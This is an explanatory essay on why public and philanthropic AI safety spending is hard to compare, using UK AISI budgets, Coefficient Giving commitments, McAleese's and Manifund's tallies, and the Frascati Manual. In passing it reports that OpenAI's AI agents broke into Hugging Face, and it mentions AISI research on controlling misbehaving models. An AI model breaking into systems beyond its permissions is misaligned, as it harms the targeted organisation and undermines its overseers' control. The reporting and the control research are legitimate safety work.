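# Accounting problems in comparing public and philanthropic AI safety spending

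## Who pays for AI safety work and what the headline figures say

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour its makers did not intend. Much of it consists of testing new models for dangerous abilities and looking for ways to keep their behaviour within set limits. Governments, private donors and AI companies pay for this work. Governments and donors publish figures for what they spend, and anyone who wants to know who pays for the field is likely to compare them.

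One comparison is between the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the UK government, and the American donor Coefficient Giving. AISI puts its funding at £66m per financial year. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $351m in 2025 to technical safety research, security and building up the field. Philanthropy seems far ahead, since the two sums would match only if the pound were worth more than five dollars.

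The UK Budget of October 2026, the Chancellor's annual statement on tax and spending, suggests the opposite. Under the heading "AI Security", HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) listed four investments, with £120m going to AISI and the rest to biosecurity and cyber defence. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, gave the total as "£415m+" in *Budget Bytes* (2026). Because a pound is worth more than a dollar, £415m is more than $351m, and the state now seems ahead. Press coverage encouraged that reading. An agency report in The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, described the plans as an expansion of AI safety funding, and Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) put the wider package at more than £700m for "AI safety and British tech firms".

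Both readings rest on true figures. They conflict because £66m is one institute's funding for a year, $351m is the total one donor promised in a year, and £415m is the sum of four announcements that the Treasury grouped together. Newer data do not resolve the conflict. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1bn in 2026, which would again make the donor's figure larger than the government's unless the pound rose to about $2.40.

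People compare public and philanthropic spending on AI safety to judge how far the field still depends on a few donors, and how much public money has changed that. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) argued that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' market value. Stan pointed out that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face.

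### The payers

Public money reaches AI safety through specialist institutes and general research agencies. AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It employs more than 100 technical staff, tests leading models before and after release, and advises ministers and allied governments on its findings. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The research agencies have far larger budgets and broader remits. For 2025–26, DSIT set capital budgets of £9.2bn for UK Research and Innovation, which funds all kinds of science, and £184m for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which backs ambitious technical projects. Each agency has a single line in the department's table, with no separate figure for AI safety.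 Counting only AISI as government spending therefore leaves out whatever the agencies give to safety researchers, while counting the agencies' whole budgets would include all the other research they fund.

Coefficient Giving dominates philanthropic funding of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The couple had given away more than $4bn by late 2025, including more than $600m in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, but the largest share went to global health, so their total giving doesn't show how much they spend on AI. Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding has grown quickly. It reports $168m in commitments for 2024, about half the 2025 figure, and in August 2026 alone it committed $352m, slightly more than in all of 2025. Smaller private funders include Longview Philanthropy and the Survival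 and Flourishing Fund. A potentially much larger one is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Its 26 per cent stake in the company was worth around $130bn in early 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

AI companies are a third payer. A comparison of public and philanthropic money leaves out what they spend on their own safety researchers, but they also provide resources to both public bodies and donors. They give AISI access to leading models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200m in model credits (prepaid use of their models) to a new AI Biosecurity Lab that the British government announced in the October package. Donors get some of their wealth from the companies. Tuna and Moskovitz held a stake in Anthropic that Forbes India estimated at $500m in November 2025, and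 they had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle so that any large return would go to philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40bn a year to American giving for all causes, though Stan describes this as a modelled projection that depends on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their stock-market listings.

Work can also move from a charity to a company. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and set up its for-profit business in 2019. Its nonprofit listed $51m in expenses for 2018 and $3.3m for 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). A chart of philanthropic spending would show a sharp drop, even though the laboratory's work continued inside the company.

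### Budget, commitment, disbursement, outturn

Money for research passes through several stages between plan and payment, and a funder can truthfully publish a figure for any of them.

A *budget* is the money that a government body is authorised or plans to spend in a period. A *commitment* is a sum that a funder promises to a recipient, often for several years, and records at the time of the promise. A *disbursement* is money that the funder pays to a recipient in a given year. An *outturn* is what a government body actually spent in a financial year, as recorded in its accounts. The Welsh Government's glossary defines this as "actual income and expenditure for the whole year".

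A hypothetical grant shows the difference. A public institute awards a university laboratory £3m over three years and budgets £1m for each year. When it signs the agreement in the first month, it commits the full £3m. The laboratory then takes six months to recruit, and by the end of the first year it has done only £0.6m of work. The institute has paid only £0.5m by then because the laboratory sent its last invoice late. Work speeds up after that, and the institute pays the final invoice just before the grant closes.

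| The same invented grant | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £1.0m | £1.0m | £1.0m | £3.0m |
| Commitment | £3.0m | – | – | £3.0m |
| Disbursement | £0.5m | £1.1m | £1.4m | £3.0m |
| Outturn | £0.6m | £1.1m | £1.3m | £3.0m |

The four measures give the same total over the life of the grant. In the first year, however, the largest is six times the smallest, and the institute could accurately report any of them as what it "spends" on the laboratory.

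The gap between the last two rows comes from a government accounting convention. HM Treasury's *supply estimates a guidance manual 2026* (2026) defines resource expenditure by the resources a body consumes in the year, so the £0.1m of work the laboratory had done but the institute had not yet paid for belongs to the first year's outturn, whereas a count of cash payments would put it in the second. This difference is small for most purposes, but treating a commitment as equivalent to any of the other figures can be badly misleading.

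Coefficient Giving's annual totals are commitments. One of its recent grants closely resembles the invented one. It renewed its funding for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, with $68m over three years, or a little under $23m a year if spread evenly.

AISI's published figures are all budgets, not outturns (actual spending). The British government sets spending limits for several years at a time in a Spending Review, and each department then asks Parliament to approve its plans for the year ahead in a Main Estimate. The government promised AISI £240m in the 2025 Spending Review, according to Out-Law News. The £66m is a yearly figure, while the £120m in the October 2026 package is on top of existing money and covers a period that the Treasury did not state. Adding the three figures together would be a mistake, because the £66m may well be part of the £240m.

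Budgets also change during the year. DSIT's figures imply that it first asked for about £620m for its main day-to-day budget in 2025–26 and had raised this to about £675m by its Supplementary Estimate, the revision that departments usually put to Parliament in January or February. A single year can therefore have two official budget figures, followed by a third figure in the accounts. According to HM Treasury's *Public spending statistics* (2026), that release contains only outturn, meaning actual spending, while a separate annual paper adds the plans for the Spending Review period.

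A pledge is less definite than any of these. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation said it would spend $25bn on health and on "AI resilience", its term for work on AI's risks, but WTOP News noted that it gave no time frame. The foundation also did not assign particular sums to particular recipients, so the pledge was not yet a commitment in the sense used here. In March 2026 the foundation added that it would give at least $1bn within the year, across areas that include life sciences and jobs as well as AI risk. It disbursed about $7.6m in 2024, the latest year with public tax data at the time. Observer named two safety research grants within that total, worth $1.95m together. These payments came before the pledge, so they are not evidence that the foundation will break it. But a table of "philanthropic funding for AI safety" could list $25bn, $1bn or $1.95m for this one donor, depending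 on which source its compiler used.

### In-house spending, external grants and contributions in kind

The other basic distinction is who does the work. *In-house spending* is money a body spends on its own staff, equipment and running costs. Statisticians call the research part intramural. An *external grant* is money a body gives to another organisation or person to do the work, which statisticians call extramural. British public accounts separate the two in principle, because HM Treasury reports staff costs and grants as separate categories of spending.

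AISI pays its own researchers and also funds outsiders, for whom it says it can mobilise more than £15m in grants. One of its programmes offers £5m in awards of up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Subtracting the £15m from the £66m would not reliably give AISI's in-house spending, because AISI does not say whether the £15m falls within a single year's funding or accumulates over several.

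Coefficient Giving's $351m is money for others to use, and much of it goes on their payrolls. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70m over two years to scale up its work, and Coefficient Giving says it often encourages the organisations it funds to plan for higher salaries and more computing power. The terms "grant" and "in-house" describe how one funder records a sum, and are a poor guide to the kind of work it buys. For example, AISI's website lists Geoffrey Irving as its chief scientist, a post on the public payroll. Coefficient Giving has since approved $160m, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new organisation led by Irving that will work on making AI systems behave as intended. The same researcher's salary can therefore count as in-house public spending in one year and as part of an external private grant in another.

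An *in-kind contribution* is something of value that an organisation supplies without payment, such as computing time, model credits or the loan of a member of staff. If a company gave the invented laboratory free use of its best model, the grant would still be £3m in every row of the table, although the laboratory could do much more with it. Real cases are harder to price. The £200m in credits for the AI Biosecurity Lab is an upper limit. AISI says it has priority access to more than £1.5bn of computing power, but that sum describes national computing programmes that other researchers also use, and AISI's own share has not been published. Early access to an unreleased model is nearly essential to AISI's central job, but it has no list price.

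## Four ways of counting and the case for each

People who compile totals for AI safety mostly count in four ways. Some add up announced totals, and others add up external grants. A few estimate all the resources that went into the work in a year, whoever did it. Many count only work within a narrow scope, such as research on catastrophic risks. A narrow scope limits which work is counted but not how it is measured, so compilers can combine it with any of the other three methods.

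A hypothetical institute shows how much the results can differ. A ministry announces £100m for it over four years. Each year the institute spends £20m on its own staff and equipment and gives £5m to universities. Half of its work concerns catastrophic risks, and half concerns fraud and bias.

| The invented institute in its first year | All its work | Catastrophic risks only |
|---|---|---|
| Announced total | £100m | £50m |
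| External grants | £5m | £2.5m |
| All resources used in the year | £25m | £12.5m |

All six figures are correct, and the largest is forty times the smallest.

*Announced totals*, such as the £415m from the October 2026 Budget, show what a government or donor has publicly promised. Ministries and the press count this way. The figures are available long before any accounts, so countries can be compared early and voters can hold ministers to their promises. But each sum covers whatever period the announcer chose. In the Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024), the American safety institute had the least announced money in a group that included the UK, the EU, Canada and Singapore, with at most $10m authorised for 2024–25. When the totals were divided by the number of years they covered, the same article called American funding "middling at best".

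*External grants* show how much money reaches researchers outside the funder. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from an online funding platform, counts this way because it serves people who want to apply for money, donate it or work in grantmaking. An applicant has little use for an institute's payroll figures. Grant lists are also itemised, so outsiders can check the entries. But a grant total leaves out most of what a body like AISI does, as well as the donors' own staff. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of 75 people working on AI safety, whose salaries are not in its grant total. A large total also doesn't mean that researchers can apply for the money. Manifund expects $250m from the OpenAI Foundation in 2026, but the foundation has no application route for AI safety work.

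Counting *all resources used in a year* shows how much work a field could pay for, whether the funder hired researchers itself or paid someone else to hire them. Official research statistics take this approach under the Frascati Manual, the OECD's handbook for measuring research. It helps to answer whether an institute can do its job. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, uses CAISI's whole operating budget when it compares the current $15m with the $84m or more a year it estimates the centre needs. CAISI's grants to outsiders would be the wrong figure, since its own staff do much of the testing. The data are hard to find because companies and universities rarely publish separate accounts for safety research, so the compiler has to estimate.

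An early attempt at this required a lot of estimation. Farquhar (2017), in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, added up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. He tried to record money when the work took place, not when a funder announced the money. He assumed that recipients of one large set of grants, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, spent nothing in 2015, 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. He put the cost of each company researcher at $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. His total rose from $1.75m in 2014 to $6.56m in 2016, with a forecast of $10.5m for 2017.

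The copy of the post hosted by AI Impacts, a research group, includes a long list of caveats. Farquhar described the 2017 data as "a very loose guess" and his company estimates as very rough. He also noted that a researcher who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI would cost about ten times as much in his model, although the value of the work might not change nearly as much. Counting people avoids this problem. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put the field at 620 full-time-equivalent technical staff, where an earlier model had predicted 484. However, comparing a headcount with a budget still requires estimating salaries.

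*A narrow scope* shows how much money goes to one set of problems. A broad total can hide how little a small field receives when related fields are better funded. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (McAleese, 2023) counts only research on risks from advanced AI, including existential risks, because McAleese considers it more neglected and more important than work on nearer-term concerns such as fairness, privacy or disinformation. Farquhar also had a practical reason for a narrow scope, since he found it hard to judge the relevance of mainstream computer science and to obtain its budgets.

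The total then depends heavily on what the compiler considers relevant. McAleese's estimate for academic research ran from $220,000 a year, if he counted only academics linked to the effective altruism movement, to $64m if he counted others as well. The researcher Gavin Leech has argued that universities do so much related work, on topics such as transparency and robustness, that their contribution is large even after a heavy discount. McAleese replied that donors such as Open Philanthropy fund most of the academic safety groups he had listed, and he settled on about $1m a year plus a government grant programme. His reply concerns who funds those groups, but it doesn't settle how much of the related research should count, which accounts for almost all of the range.

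### How McAleese built his total

McAleese wrote his overview to help researchers find funding, and in January 2025 he updated it with figures for 2024. He picked out the AI safety grants from the databases of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and other major funders. If a funder also supported other causes, he counted only part of its giving. For 2024 he included $13.2m of the $19.86m that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave, and $4m of the $5.4m from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects.

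He then dropped Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund from Open Philanthropy's total to reduce double counting, since those grants made up a large part of the fund's money. He also left out grants that the FTX Future Fund made after August 2022, because the bankruptcy of its parent company forced many recipients to return the money.

The chart records large multi-year grants in the year they were awarded. An $11m grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, meant to last five years, appears in 2021, and McAleese cites it to explain why Open Philanthropy's giving seems to fluctuate from year to year. In effect, the chart counts external grants with a narrow scope and records them as commitments.

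AI companies do not publish grants to their own employees, so McAleese separately estimated what their safety teams would cost if they were nonprofits. He multiplied the estimated number of safety researchers by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover overheads. For Anthropic he assumed between 10 and 40 researchers at about $600,000 each. His central estimate for Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and the smaller firm Conjecture together was $32m a year, with a range of $19m to $54m.

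McAleese doubled wages to estimate total expenses, a rule of thumb based on two tax returns. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research. Using 1.6 for every company would lower the central estimate to about $26m, and using 3.3 would raise it to about $53m, so this assumption could move the result across most of the published range. The staff numbers are also old, dating from when Anthropic had 164 employees.

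McAleese thinks his figures are probably too low. His chart leaves out company spending, individual donations and most academic grants, and he suspects that companies spend more on computing than his multiplier allows. He also marked his 2024 figure for the Future of Life Institute as uncertain because the institute had not yet published a summary of its grants.

A later figure suggests he was right about the direction, at least for the largest donor. He credited Open Philanthropy with $63.6m for 2024, while the donor's own count was $168m. Differences in scope probably explain part of the gap, since the donor also counts security and field-building. Grants missing from the public database may explain some of the rest.

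### How the Funder Bulletin builds its table

Manifund's bulletin uses the best public figure it can find for each funder, and these figures vary widely in quality. For Coefficient Giving, it adds up the public grant lists of two funds, which as of October 2026 showed $324.3m and $85m for 2025, or $409m together. The $30m for Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, rests on one sentence in the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* page, which reports "around $30 million in grants in 2025". Macroscopic also funds animal welfare, and the page does not separate those grants from its AI safety grants.

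Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is harder to track because it sends reports on its private funds only to donors, as it explained in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. The summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* therefore used a running total on Longview's website, which covered all its AI giving since 2018. The total was $89m at the end of 2025 and $266m in June 2026. The *Bulletin* treated the $177m difference as half a year's giving and doubled it to estimate about $350m for 2026.

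Doubling assumes that giving continues at the same pace, which is doubtful when a few large grants can dominate a year. The starting figure also looks doubtful. A Longview employee had said that the organisation directed over $60m in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. If the $89m was up to date, that leaves less than $29m for the seven years before 2025, and 2024 alone could account for most of it. The website may have been out of date at the end of the year, in which case part of the increase was earlier giving that Longview had only just added.

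By November Manifund had replaced the extrapolation with a lower figure of $200m, a target that Longview had stated in hiring materials and since taken down. The bulletin's summer estimate for the Survival and Flourishing Fund was $30m for 2026, the midpoint of the fund's own plan, but the fund's main round alone recommended $63m. Such forecasts can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and a ranking of funders for the current year depends on them.

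Manifund describes many of its numbers as best guesses and warns that some money may appear in more than one row, though it doubts that this changes the overall picture. It also found that the 2025 total for one of Coefficient Giving's two funds had fallen by $12m within two weeks, apparently because the donor had changed the dates or categories of some grants. Large recent grants, including the $160m for Resolution, were missing from the public database.

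The $409m is still higher than Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351m, probably because it includes everything listed under two funds, one of which is named for global catastrophic risks in general. The two figures differ in scope, so $409m is not a correction of $351m.

Manifund has also built *Trace*, a database that lists grants individually. *Announcing Trace* put its contents at $2.8bn across more than 4,500 grants, and by November the total was $3.5bn across more than 4,900. The money had grown by a quarter and the number of grants by less than a tenth, so very large grants or new lump-sum estimates must account for much of the increase. Manifund warns users that AI did most of the sorting by cause, and that totals for funders who don't report are guesses.

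### Public and private money in the same table

The bulletin's main table contains no government funders, but two tables in the discussion of McAleese's overview combine public and private money. McAleese made one of them, for 2024. A reader who found the overview confusing compiled the other from the overview and a few other sources.

| AI safety funding in 2024, $m | McAleese | The reader |
|---|---|---|
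| Open Philanthropy | 63.6 | 80 |
| Jaan Tallinn, mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | 13.2 | 20 |
| Future of Life Institute | 5 | 30 |
| US National Science Foundation | 10 | 5 |
| UK Foundation Model Taskforce | – | 20 |
| AI companies' own safety work | – | 30 |
| AI industry grant programmes | 12.9 | – |
| Others | 6.5 | 4 |
| Total | 111.2 | 189 |

McAleese's table counts external grants from both public and philanthropic funders. It includes the American government because the National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a grant programme for safety research, but omits the British government because its taskforce, the forerunner of AISI, was spending largely in-house. This method is consistent, but it doesn't measure total government spending on AI safety. Even the table's one government line includes private money, since Open Philanthropy supplied $5m of the $20m that the NSF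 planned to award over two years.

The reader's table covers more payers and uses a different method for almost every one. The figure for Open Philanthropy is projected from past grants, and the figure for companies is an estimate of the resources they used. For the Future of Life Institute, the reader took a $600m cryptocurrency donation, assumed it would sell for $300m, and spread that over ten years. For the taskforce, the reader converted an announced total of £100m to $20m a year, while noting that the number of years was unclear.

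The estimated public share of spending depends largely on how the compiler treats the £100m British announcement. The share is 9 per cent in McAleese's own table and about 13 per cent in the reader's total. It would have been about 45 per cent if the whole £100m, about $130m at the exchange rate McAleese used, had been counted in 2024. None of these figures is a sound estimate, because each depends on how that one announcement was counted.

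A comparison can remain sound even when its figures cover different periods. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compared $20.4bn in American public contracts and grants for AI of all kinds over the twelve years from 2013 to 2024 with $285.9bn of private investment in 2025 alone. The private figure is 14 times the public total and about 168 times the public average for one year, so correcting the mismatch strengthens the report's conclusion that public investment is modest by comparison. Public and philanthropic spending on AI safety are much closer together, so the same kind of correction can change which is larger.

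### The choices that separate them

The ways of counting differ on five questions, the first of which is *who does the work*. McAleese's total includes $9.9m in grants that OpenAI made to outside safety researchers in 2024, but not the pay of OpenAI's own safety researchers. A count of all resources used would include both.

*Timing* can produce different figures for a single donor. Manifund cites a September 2026 report that the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815m in commitments across all its programmes, approved more than $750m in grant agreements and disbursed nearly $200m. A total based on announcements would use the $815m, while a measure of resources used would start from the amount disbursed and include only what recipients had spent.

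The treatment of *in-kind value* matters most when a company gives computing power. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. An announced total would include the full sum at the donor's own valuation. Manifund leaves the commitment out of its table. Counting the resources used would require data on how much computing researchers used each year and what it cost.

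*Scope* can change even when the label stays the same. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped topics the first edition covered, including bias, privacy and copyright. Anyone who used each edition to define AI safety would have recorded a fall in spending between the two, even if no funder had changed a grant.

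*Overlap* arises when money passes through several organisations. Coefficient Giving awarded $25.6m over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants. Adding up both funders' grants can therefore count the same dollar twice. A count of resources used would record that dollar once, when the final recipient spent it.

Public and private work can also overlap. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports grants of $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for evaluations that the EU AI Office needs to enforce European law. Counting by payer classifies that $700,000 as philanthropic, while counting the resources behind the regulator's testing would classify it as public.

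## Staff on the payroll compared with grants to outsiders

AISI mostly employs researchers, while Coefficient Giving mostly pays organisations that employ them. A list of grants therefore includes nearly all of Coefficient Giving's support for AI safety but only a small part of AISI's. Even if AISI had paid out £15m in grants in 2025–26 alone, more than three-quarters of its £66m for that year would not appear on any grant list.

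Much of the donor's money also ends up as pay, but only the recipients record it as such. The donor's total leaves out its own staff too, but this matters much less than leaving out AISI's staff would, because they account for most of the institute's spending. At $300,000 each, the figure Farquhar assumes for company researchers, the 75 people in Manifund's estimate would add $22.5m, or about 2 per cent of the $1bn that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

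### AISI's place in the accounts

The AI Security Institute describes itself on its website as a directorate, or division, of the ministry DSIT, so its spending falls within DSIT's accounts. It has policy, operations and strategy teams as well as 100 or more technical staff, so its payroll covers more than research.

DSIT's annual report, published in July (DSIT 2026), puts the department's actual spending for 2025–26 at £15.5bn. A chart and a table break this total down by area, but neither has a line for AISI. The chart has separate figures for the communications regulator Ofcom (£34m) and the Information Commissioner's Office (£11m), so size doesn't explain the omission, but both are separate bodies that DSIT sponsors. The report's commentary mentions a £21.3m underspend in the department's AI group, which DSIT attributes to a supercomputer project, but this figure doesn't show what AISI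 spent.

The documents that support DSIT's requests to Parliament are no more specific. In its memorandum on the 2026–27 Main Estimate, DSIT sorts its spending under five headings, none of which is for AISI. It puts AI under "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media Sectors", together with broadband and Ofcom.

AISI has its own line in the department's plans for research and development (R&D). DSIT (2025) allocated it £66m for 2025–26, and a later table by DSIT (2025) gives it £60m a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30. The £240m Spending Review settlement covers those four later years, so it does not include the £66m. DSIT warned that the figures in the later table "will not necessarily reconcile to outturn data", because it wants to be free to move money between years and programmes. The tables show the funding planned for AISI but not actual spending.

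DSIT counts research as capital spending, the category it uses for things whose value lasts beyond the year, such as broadband infrastructure. Ordinary staff costs come under its day-to-day budget. Because the whole £66m is in the R&D budget, any AISI salaries it covers count as capital and do not appear in the day-to-day budget.

The £66m may also understate what AISI costs. DSIT has a separate budget heading, "Capability", for corporate functions and running costs, which may pay for AISI's share of legal advice, personnel work or buildings. DSIT has not said how it divides these costs.

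Even this limited series may now be interrupted. Eight days after DSIT published its annual report, the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* announced that other departments would take over DSIT's functions and that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister. Most of the science budget will not go to the Cabinet Office. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that UK Research and Innovation will join the new business and science department, so AISI and the main research agencies will no longer share a parent department. The Cabinet Office may not publish a table of research allocations.

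The transfer has also made public descriptions of AISI inconsistent. The Cabinet Office published *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) in September, but AISI's own website still listed the institute as part of DSIT at the end of November.

Departments can fix some breaks by restating earlier years under the new structure. In its annual report, DSIT did this for the four years before 2025–26. An outsider cannot do the same for AISI because there is no AISI outturn to subtract from DSIT's old totals and add to the Cabinet Office's.

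A reorganisation can also change the category of a cost. When the UK Space Agency joined DSIT's core department in April 2026, the pay of its corporate staff moved from the capital budget to the administration budget. If the Cabinet Office treats AISI's support staff the same way, AISI's research allocation could fall without anyone leaving. Dunlop warned in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that such changes can also cost hundreds of millions of pounds, partly for new IT and for aligning civil servants' salaries. Higher spending on AISI in 2026–27 might therefore include the cost of moving it.

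### The full cost of one researcher

A grant and a payroll can record different costs for the same job. For example, a public institute and a British nonprofit might each employ a researcher on £100,000 a year, with the nonprofit paying for the post from a foundation grant.

All the inputs in this example are assumptions, not figures from AISI or Coefficient Giving. The institute contributes 29 per cent of salary to the researcher's pension, roughly the rate that departments pay into the civil service scheme, and the nonprofit contributes 8 per cent. Both employers pay National Insurance, a payroll tax, at 15 per cent of salary above £5,000. Each also needs £60,000 a year for the researcher's office and equipment, shared services such as personnel and finance, and management. The foundation pays the researcher's employment costs and allows another 20 per cent for overheads. The example leaves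 out computing power on both sides.

| Invented annual cost of one researcher | Institute | Nonprofit, amount of the grant | Nonprofit, full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | £100,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Employer's pension contribution | £29,000 | £8,000 | £8,000 |
| Employer's National Insurance | £14,250 | £14,250 | £14,250 |
| Office and equipment | £15,000 | – | £15,000 |
| Shared services | £20,000 | – | £20,000 |
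| Management | £25,000 | – | £25,000 |
| Overhead that the funder allows | – | £24,450 | – |
| Total | £203,250 | £146,700 | £182,250 |

With all costs included, the public researcher costs about 12 per cent more than the nonprofit's, and the pension accounts for the whole difference. Comparing the institute's full cost with the grant alone gives a gap of 39 per cent, mostly because the foundation limits overheads. The nonprofit has to find another £35,550 from other donors or its reserves. To cover everything, the foundation would have to allow overheads of about 49 per cent.

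The result depends heavily on pay. If the nonprofit offered £150,000 to compete with AI companies, the grant would rise to £220,500 and exceed the cost of the institute's researcher. This is realistic, because Coefficient Giving often encourages the organisations it funds to plan for higher salaries.

The £60,000 for overheads could also be too low for a government institute. In 2024–25, DSIT's gross administration costs under the Capability heading were £209.6m, of which £84.1m was staff costs, according to a ministerial answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). Excluding depreciation and a large programme to replace shared services, other costs under that heading were about £1.02 for every £1 of staff costs. Applying that ratio to the invented civil servant would raise the full cost from £203,250 to about £289,000. That is probably too high, because those central costs support the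 whole department and not just the staff whose pay appears under the heading.

Even at £289,000 each, 100 technical staff would cost £28.9m, less than half of AISI's £66m. The rest has to cover AISI's other costs, including its other teams and its grants. Dividing £66m by 100 therefore gives a poor estimate of what a government safety researcher costs, at £660,000 a head.

### Counting research where people do it

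To get round this problem, organisations can follow the OECD's Frascati Manual and report their in-house (intramural) research spending, whoever provides the money, separately from what they pay others to do.

National totals add up only intramural spending. A ministry's grant to a university counts once, when the university spends it, and spending on the ministry's own researchers goes into the same total. Organisations report where their research money came from, so statisticians can still work out how much of the research the government or a foundation funded.

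The invented institute from the previous section shows how much this changes a comparison. It spends £20m a year on its own staff and equipment and gives £5m to universities. An invented foundation gives £10m to universities and £15m to independent nonprofits. For simplicity, all the money goes on research, and the recipients spend their grants within the year.

| Who does the research | Paid for by the government | Paid for by the foundation |
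|---|---|---|
| The government institute | £20m | – |
| Universities | £5m | £10m |
| Independent nonprofits | – | £15m |
| Total | £25m | £25m |

The grant lists would show £5m from the government and £25m from the foundation, so philanthropy would appear to spend five times as much, even though the two spend the same amount under the manual's method.

Intramural spending includes wages, employers' pension contributions, payroll taxes and overheads. In the single-researcher example, the nonprofit's intramural spending under the manual would therefore be £182,250, although the foundation's grant was only £146,700. The remaining £35,550 would appear under whichever source paid it.

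British statistics already follow this method. DSIT's annual report defines the country's gross expenditure on R&D as the combined spending of businesses, universities, government and private nonprofits. If Coefficient Giving paid a British laboratory for safety research, the British total would include the work, and the money would be recorded as coming from abroad.

The method has practical drawbacks for anyone studying AI safety. The latest national total in DSIT's report of July 2026 was for 2023, and a lag of two or three years makes the data much less useful in a field where the largest donor doubled its commitments between 2024 and 2025. The figures also mix different kinds of year, because businesses and nonprofits report by calendar year, the government by financial year and universities by academic year. The official categories have no heading for AI safety, so a compiler would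 have to collect the figures from each laboratory.

### How much of AISI's work counts as research

Under the manual, work is research only if it is new, creative and systematic, has an uncertain outcome, and produces results that others could reproduce or use. Routine testing, policy advice, teaching, and grant selection and management do not qualify. DSIT places AISI's entire allocation in its R&D budget, but several of AISI's activities fall outside this definition.

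Some of AISI's work clearly qualifies, such as its large experiments on how AI models persuade people, which it published in the journal *Science*. Its studies of how to keep control of a model that doesn't behave as intended would also qualify, since nobody yet knows which methods will work.

Testing is harder to classify. AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models, and some of those tests produced general findings. In one comparison of cyber abilities, it found that two recent open models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. This finding should count as research because it is new knowledge obtained by a systematic method. Running established tests on a company's next model to help decide whether it is ready for release is closer to a product inspection.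 If the staff first had to invent a harder test, inventing it would count as research. The work could still count if the results were kept secret, because the manual also covers companies' confidential research.

Most advice to ministers fails the test. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AISI to publish *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, in which the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), had briefed him on the growing risks of AI. Writing such a briefing and discussing it with the Prime Minister are policy advice, though the experiments behind it may be research.

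Most of AISI's international work would fall outside the definition for similar reasons. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion before a G20 meeting, and Burnham is offering AISI's expertise to other countries. Developing a new way to measure a risk would be research, but negotiating a text or showing another government how to use an existing test would not.

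AISI does not publish how its staff divide their time, so outsiders cannot calculate the research share. If £15m of the £66m went on grants, £51m would remain for everything else. If 70 per cent of that £51m met the definition of research, AISI's intramural research would come to £35.7m, which is £15.3m less than if all of it did.

A fair comparison would apply the same definition to the donor. Coefficient Giving's $351m for 2025 includes money for building the field, and some of that pays for training, which the manual excludes. Removing policy advice from AISI's total but leaving training in Coefficient Giving's would overstate philanthropic spending.

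The manual's definition is too narrow for most questions about AI safety. A government pays an institute like AISI partly so that ministers will understand what the tests found. A compiler can count money where the work takes place, as the manual does, and still include policy work and training, as long as the same rule applies to everyone.

### Whether in-house work is funding for the field

People who compile these totals differ on whether they count a government's own staff. Manifund and McAleese leave out the British institute, while the Institute for Progress counts the whole budget of CAISI, the American equivalent.

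Spending totals that leave out in-house work are useful to grant applicants and to anyone who wants to know how secure independent groups are. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding a nonprofit, AISI's budget could keep it open only if AISI gave it a grant. A growing government institute could even hurt nonprofits by hiring their staff.

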